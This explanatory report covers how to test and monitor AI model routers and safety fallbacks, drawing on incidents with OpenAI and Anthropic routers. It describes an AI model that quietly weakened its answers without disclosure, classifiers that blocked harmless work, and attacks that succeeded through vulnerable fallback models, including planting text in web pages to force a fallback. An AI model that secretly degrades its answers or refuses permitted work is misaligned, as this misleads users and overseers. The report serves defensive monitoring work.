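The next test is whether every path has equally good safeguards. The evaluator forces the same harmful requests down each path in turn, including fallback paths, and measures how many each one stops. If every path stops the same share s of any mix of harmful requests, then

H = 1 − s

whichever way the router divides them. In the example, raising path B to 95% would leave 50 harmful requests getting through under either split. The test should also run under heavy load, in case the system drops checks when it is busy.

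Even leading models differ in how strong their safeguards are. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. A pool that mixes such models needs additional checks on those with weaker safeguards. If an operator can't provide those checks, it can limit the router much as *ROPE* does, letting it add checks to a default set but never remove any.

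Forced routes and test sets can't cover requests that nobody anticipated, so the operator should also send a random sample of live requests to the strongest check, whatever route they took. The sample must be chosen independently of the router's score, or it will miss the same requests the router misjudges. In the example, if the operator double-checked 10% of path B's traffic with a check that catches 95% of harmful requests, it would find about 48 harmful requests before the routing change and 86 after it, while the number of harmful requests logged on path A fell from 475 to 95.

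The sample has to be large enough to tell a real change from chance. A 1% sample would find about five before and nine after, a difference that could easily be chance. A person should also review what the double-check flags, because many of its alarms will be false when harmful requests are rare. The sample gives a lower limit on the harm passing through path B, because it doesn't count harmful requests that both checks miss.

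## Monitoring a router after release

Tests before release cover only the requests and faults that someone thought of. Companies have used routers to serve very large numbers of users since August 2025, and the problems they had are a good guide to what an operator should watch.

### ChatGPT's automatic router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from live use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct.

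On launch day, GPT-5's router "broke and was out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Many users assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, Fortune (2025) reported, so they had little chance of diagnosing the problem. In the longer version of the statement that Willison reproduced, Altman also promised to adjust the router's decision boundary and to show more clearly which model was answering. OpenAI then added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto", and The Decoder reported that users could see which model had answered by hovering over a button.

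In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew automatic routing from free users and those on its cheapest subscription and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions kept the router. In four months the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), but OpenAI reportedly withdrew it because it had also reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, as they preferred speed to better answers. If that is right, the router was sending people to stronger models as intended, but its designers had underestimated how much users disliked waiting.

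OpenAI is still extending automatic model selection. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported in November that its always-on agents, called Dots, will pick a model for each task from a list that includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and may use several models on one job.

### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI also began routing for safety. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

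Late that month, users found from telemetry that some of their prompts were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety, according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which lex-au published on a personal site. A day later, in the statement Willison quoted, Nick Turley said that the switch lasts for single messages and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that the trigger had widened from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic.

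This routing moves people to a more careful model, so the main complaint was that they weren't told about the switch. People who had deliberately chosen one model got another, and they would find out only if they asked.

### Requests flagged as dangerous

In February 2026 a programmer using GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering (*Ask HN*, 2026). This is one person's log, but it records the model's name directly. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that when a classifier detects signs of suspicious cyber activity, the whole request goes to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Repeated flags can send all of an account's requests there. By late April users could see the switch in an on-screen notice and in the logs. Programmers had reported dozens of false alarms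 on ordinary work, but a count of complaints doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI chose a different design for GPT-5.6. When a request looks risky, the answer waits for an additional automated check, and OpenAI may offer the user a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI says that other safeguards still apply and that this control will never switch models silently. The delay can still lead the user, rather than the router, to move a suspicious request away from the additional check. That may be acceptable if Luna can do less harm, but OpenAI would need to record what happens to flagged requests retried with Luna to know.

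Anthropic uses fallback on a larger scale. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 with additional classifiers. When these flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, and that it had set the classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, gives examples from two security researchers soon after the release. One couldn't get Fable to read a blog post, and the other's requests for secure code were treated as cybersecurity work. The second researcher still thought it right to start strict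 and loosen the classifiers later.

Claude Fable 5 went offline because of US export controls. It returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind those controls "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The current version, Fable 5.2, released on November 9, keeps cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

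One of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph deep in the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would quietly weaken its answers on cutting-edge AI development. After a backlash, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible by falling back to Opus 4.8 and showing a notice, according to Silicon Canals. A log of model names would not have revealed the original safeguard, because it weakened the answers without switching models.

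According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, and after a fallback the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback, and an attacker might plant alarming text in a web page to push an agent onto the older model. A single false alarm can also affect many later messages, so an operator should count those messages as well as the triggers.

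### When the test includes the fallback

Scores for separate models don't show how well a routed system works, because that also depends on which requests each model gets. The GPT-5 card gives its component models separate names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states in each section whether the test used the additional safeguards, and its tests of attacks on agents included the fallback. paddo (2026) collects the results in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

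| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share of requests that went to a fallback model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker targeting coding agents | 95% | None on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself |
| Stronger attacker | 64% | All through the fallback, none on Fable's 2,826 own answers |
| Agents operating a computer or browser | not given | 21 of 29 through a fallback |

(paddo describes the last test as computer use, while a second commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes it as browsing.)

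The safety mechanism sent the most suspicious requests to a model that was vulnerable to attack. The comparison probably makes Fable look more resistant than it is, because the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous. Nobody knows how many of those diverted attacks Fable would have resisted. The fallback is also meant to keep expert hacking skills from attackers, and these figures don't measure how well it does that.

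Anthropic's alignment tests give a fairer comparison because they measure both the complete system and the model alone. Fable with its fallbacks was "slightly less aligned" than Mythos because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The commentary suggests falling back to Opus 5, which is more robust. By autumn 2026, Anthropic did this for biology and chemistry but still used Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

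Fallbacks also reduce capability on unrelated work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo found no cybersecurity tasks in the set, and Anthropic attributes the gap to its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### What customers can find out

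Companies differ in how they reveal a safety intervention, and one company may handle its app and its programming interface (API) differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the last row.

| Service | What happens to the request | How the customer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive topics (September 2025) | A reasoning model or a specialised GPT-5 answers | By asking |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex (April 2026) | GPT-5.2 answers | Notice, and the model's name in the logs |
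| Codex with GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | The answer waits, and the user may choose a faster model | Message on screen |
| Claude apps with Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 answers | Notice, and a label on the answer |
| Claude API with Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | No answer, unless the customer has set up a fallback | A stated reason for stopping |
| OpenAI API, cyber models (November 2026) | An error, or temporary loss of access | An error code |

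Safety monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, and says it uses the data only for safety, not for training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, refused to submit its private questions on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The directory LLM Reference lists a routing service, AIRouter, that can choose a model using anonymised patterns.

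Cloudflare's Auto Router, a router designed to save money that has been in public beta since October 2026, scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, and it cost a third as much. Practitioners doubted that its estimate of the stakes would stay reliable in a long agent session, where a step that looks harmless can depend on something said much earlier.

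Customers can check such figures on their own work, and Microsoft encourages them to measure cost and quality this way in *Model router in Foundry Models*. Michelin did so with the automatic mode of GitHub's Copilot and turned it off by default after three days of measurements (Masseboeuf, 2026, *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*).

### Detecting a substituted model from outside

A customer who distrusts the label can test the answers. The simplest test sends questions with known answers and compares the accuracy with the advertised model's. If the real model is right with probability p₀ and the suspected mixture with probability p₁, the number of questions needed is about

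n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

for a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 90% chance of detecting a real substitution. Suppose the advertised model scores 90% and a cheaper one 80%. If the cheaper model answers everything, about 100 questions are enough. If it answers only one request in ten, accuracy falls to 89% and the test needs about 8,000.

The test takes fewer queries with better prompts. One model might say seven half the time when asked for a random number from one to ten, and another a fifth of the time, in which case the same formula gives 20 queries. A more general method is to collect whole answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and measure how far apart the two sets are. The tester then shuffles the labels showing which source each answer came from many times, remeasuring the distance each time.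 If hardly any shuffle produces a distance as large as the original, the two sources differ.

A difference in answers doesn't prove fraud, because a new system prompt, a different randomness setting or a compressed version of the same model can also cause one. Testers can compare against a trusted copy only if the model's weights are public. For a closed model, they have to rely on answers collected earlier, and the company may have openly updated the model since then.

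Selective routing is harder to detect, because the test prompts may never trigger it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 used its fallback for about 8% of the firm's tasks, while Vals AI, another tester, reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On one set of graduate science questions, Vals scored Fable at 93.18% when the fallback's answers counted and 55.56% when blocked requests counted as failures. An auditor who sent only arithmetic questions would probably have missed the routing. Test prompts therefore have to resemble the requests that a customer suspects the service of diverting.

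Logs are much better evidence where they exist. In July 2026, many users thought Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmark took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### What to log

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded Fable's fallbacks in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. An operator can avoid this by keeping one record per request with:

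- the router's version, its score for every pool member and the threshold
- the model it chose, the model that actually answered and the reason for any difference
- every check that ran, with its version, score and decision
- cost and delay, including blocked attempts, since Anthropic charges for some of those
- whether the choice was random, and with what probability

Operators can keep the text of each request in a separate store with tighter access and earlier deletion. The route alone can reveal a request's topic, so the main log needs protection too.

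### Trying other models on a random share

A router's log shows how well the chosen model did, but not how another would have done. If the router sends every easy-looking request to a cheap model, the log will never contain evidence that a stronger one would have helped. Sending a small random share of those requests to other models fixes this.

Suppose the cheap model gets 70,000 requests a day and the operator diverts 1% of them, or 700, to the strong one. Graders mark the strong model's 700 answers and 700 of the cheap model's. If the strong model is right on 86% and the cheap one on 80%, the gain is six percentage points with a standard error of about two. One day is enough to show that the strong model does better on average. Finding out which requests benefit from the strong model takes longer, because the operator has to divide the sample by topic or score.

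The same records can estimate how a new router would have performed:

V = (1/n) Σ 1[mₜ = r(xₜ)] yₜ / pₜ

Here xₜ is a logged request, mₜ is the model that answered it, yₜ is the result, pₜ is the probability with which the old system chose that model, and r is the new router. The indicator 1[·] keeps only the requests for which the new router chooses the same model as the old system. Dividing by pₜ gives rare choices more weight, so a result from a model that had a 1% chance of being chosen counts 100 times. The estimate is noisy when pₜ is small and impossible when it is zero, so the log must include pₜ.

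Random choice should never remove a safety check. For risky requests, the operator can run the other model in the background and discard its answer. This works for single answers but not for an agent's later steps, because those depend on the earlier ones, as Gonuguntla's experiments showed.

### How long a rise in harm takes to detect

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and 0.1% of them end in harm that its usual checks miss. If the operator double-checks a random 1% of requests with a checker that catches everything, the expected number of harmful cases found is

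100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 per day

If the harm rate doubles, the expected number of cases rises from one a day to two. Two cases in a day are common even at the old rate, so one day's count is weak evidence of a change. A daily alarm set at five cases would go off by chance about once in 273 days. After a doubling, it would take 19 days on average to go off.

Adding up counts over two weeks is somewhat better. The operator then expects 14 cases at the old rate and 28 at the new one. An alarm set at 24 cases has a 0.9% chance of being a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. By the end of the two weeks, about 1,400 additional harmful cases have occurred. A real checker would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it flags about ten of them for every real case, so a person has to confirm the cases before they count.

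Sampling by risk speeds this up. Suppose a risk score places 70% of harmful cases in the top tenth of requests. The operator still double-checks 1,000 a day but takes 800 from that tenth and 200 from the rest. The expected number found is

70 × (800 / 10,000) + 30 × (200 / 90,000) ≈ 5.7 per day

so the sample reaches 14 expected cases in about two and a half days instead of two weeks. To estimate the total, the operator divides each group's count by its sampling rate. A case from the top tenth then stands for 12.5 cases and one from the rest for 450.

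Risk-based sampling works only if cases of the new harm get high risk scores. If all 100 additional daily cases had low scores, the risk-based sample would find about one more every four or five days, while the plain random sample would find one more every day. An operator who has the resources should run both.

### Alarms, retraining and fallback

A broken router is much easier to detect than a rise in harm. If 30% of requests normally go to the strong model, the chance that 50 independent requests in a row go to the weak one is 0.7⁵⁰, or about two in 100 million. At 100,000 requests a day, 50 arrive in under a minute. An alarm on each model's share of requests could have flagged a fault like the one at GPT-5's launch almost at once, if the fault left the reasoning model unused.

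| Signal | What a change may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's share of requests | Broken router, new mix of requests or a rerouting attack | Use the fixed model if routing has stopped; otherwise compare requests by topic |
| Chosen model differs from the one that answered | Provider fault or safety switch | Check the recorded reason |
| Check coverage on a fixed set of harmful prompts | A new route avoids a check | Restore the previous router version |
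| Results on prompts repeated every day | A provider has updated its model | Measure that model again and refit the router |
| Confirmed harm in the random sample | New kind of harm or weaker checks | Send the affected route through the strongest check |

A router becomes outdated when a model in its pool is added, is removed or changes version, so the operator should refit and retest it after each change. The fallback model needs the same tests, including attacks, because it may get the most suspicious traffic.

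If the router crashes or times out, a fixed model can take over, as SATzilla's backup solver did. Operators can also reroute traffic when a provider fails. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) did this automatically for GPT-5.3-Codex while its supplier returned errors. A backup has to handle the full load and have the same checks as the normal path, so operators should test the backup by switching to it occasionally before they need it. Switching to the backup when the router's confidence is low is less dependable, because a router can be confident about requests unlike any it has seen.

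If a safety check is down, a router shouldn't pass requests to a model without one. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to keep audit logs, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and "fail closed" when review is unavailable, meaning the action doesn't go ahead. An operator can likewise block any route whose check has stopped running and let low-risk requests continue on a route where the checks still work.
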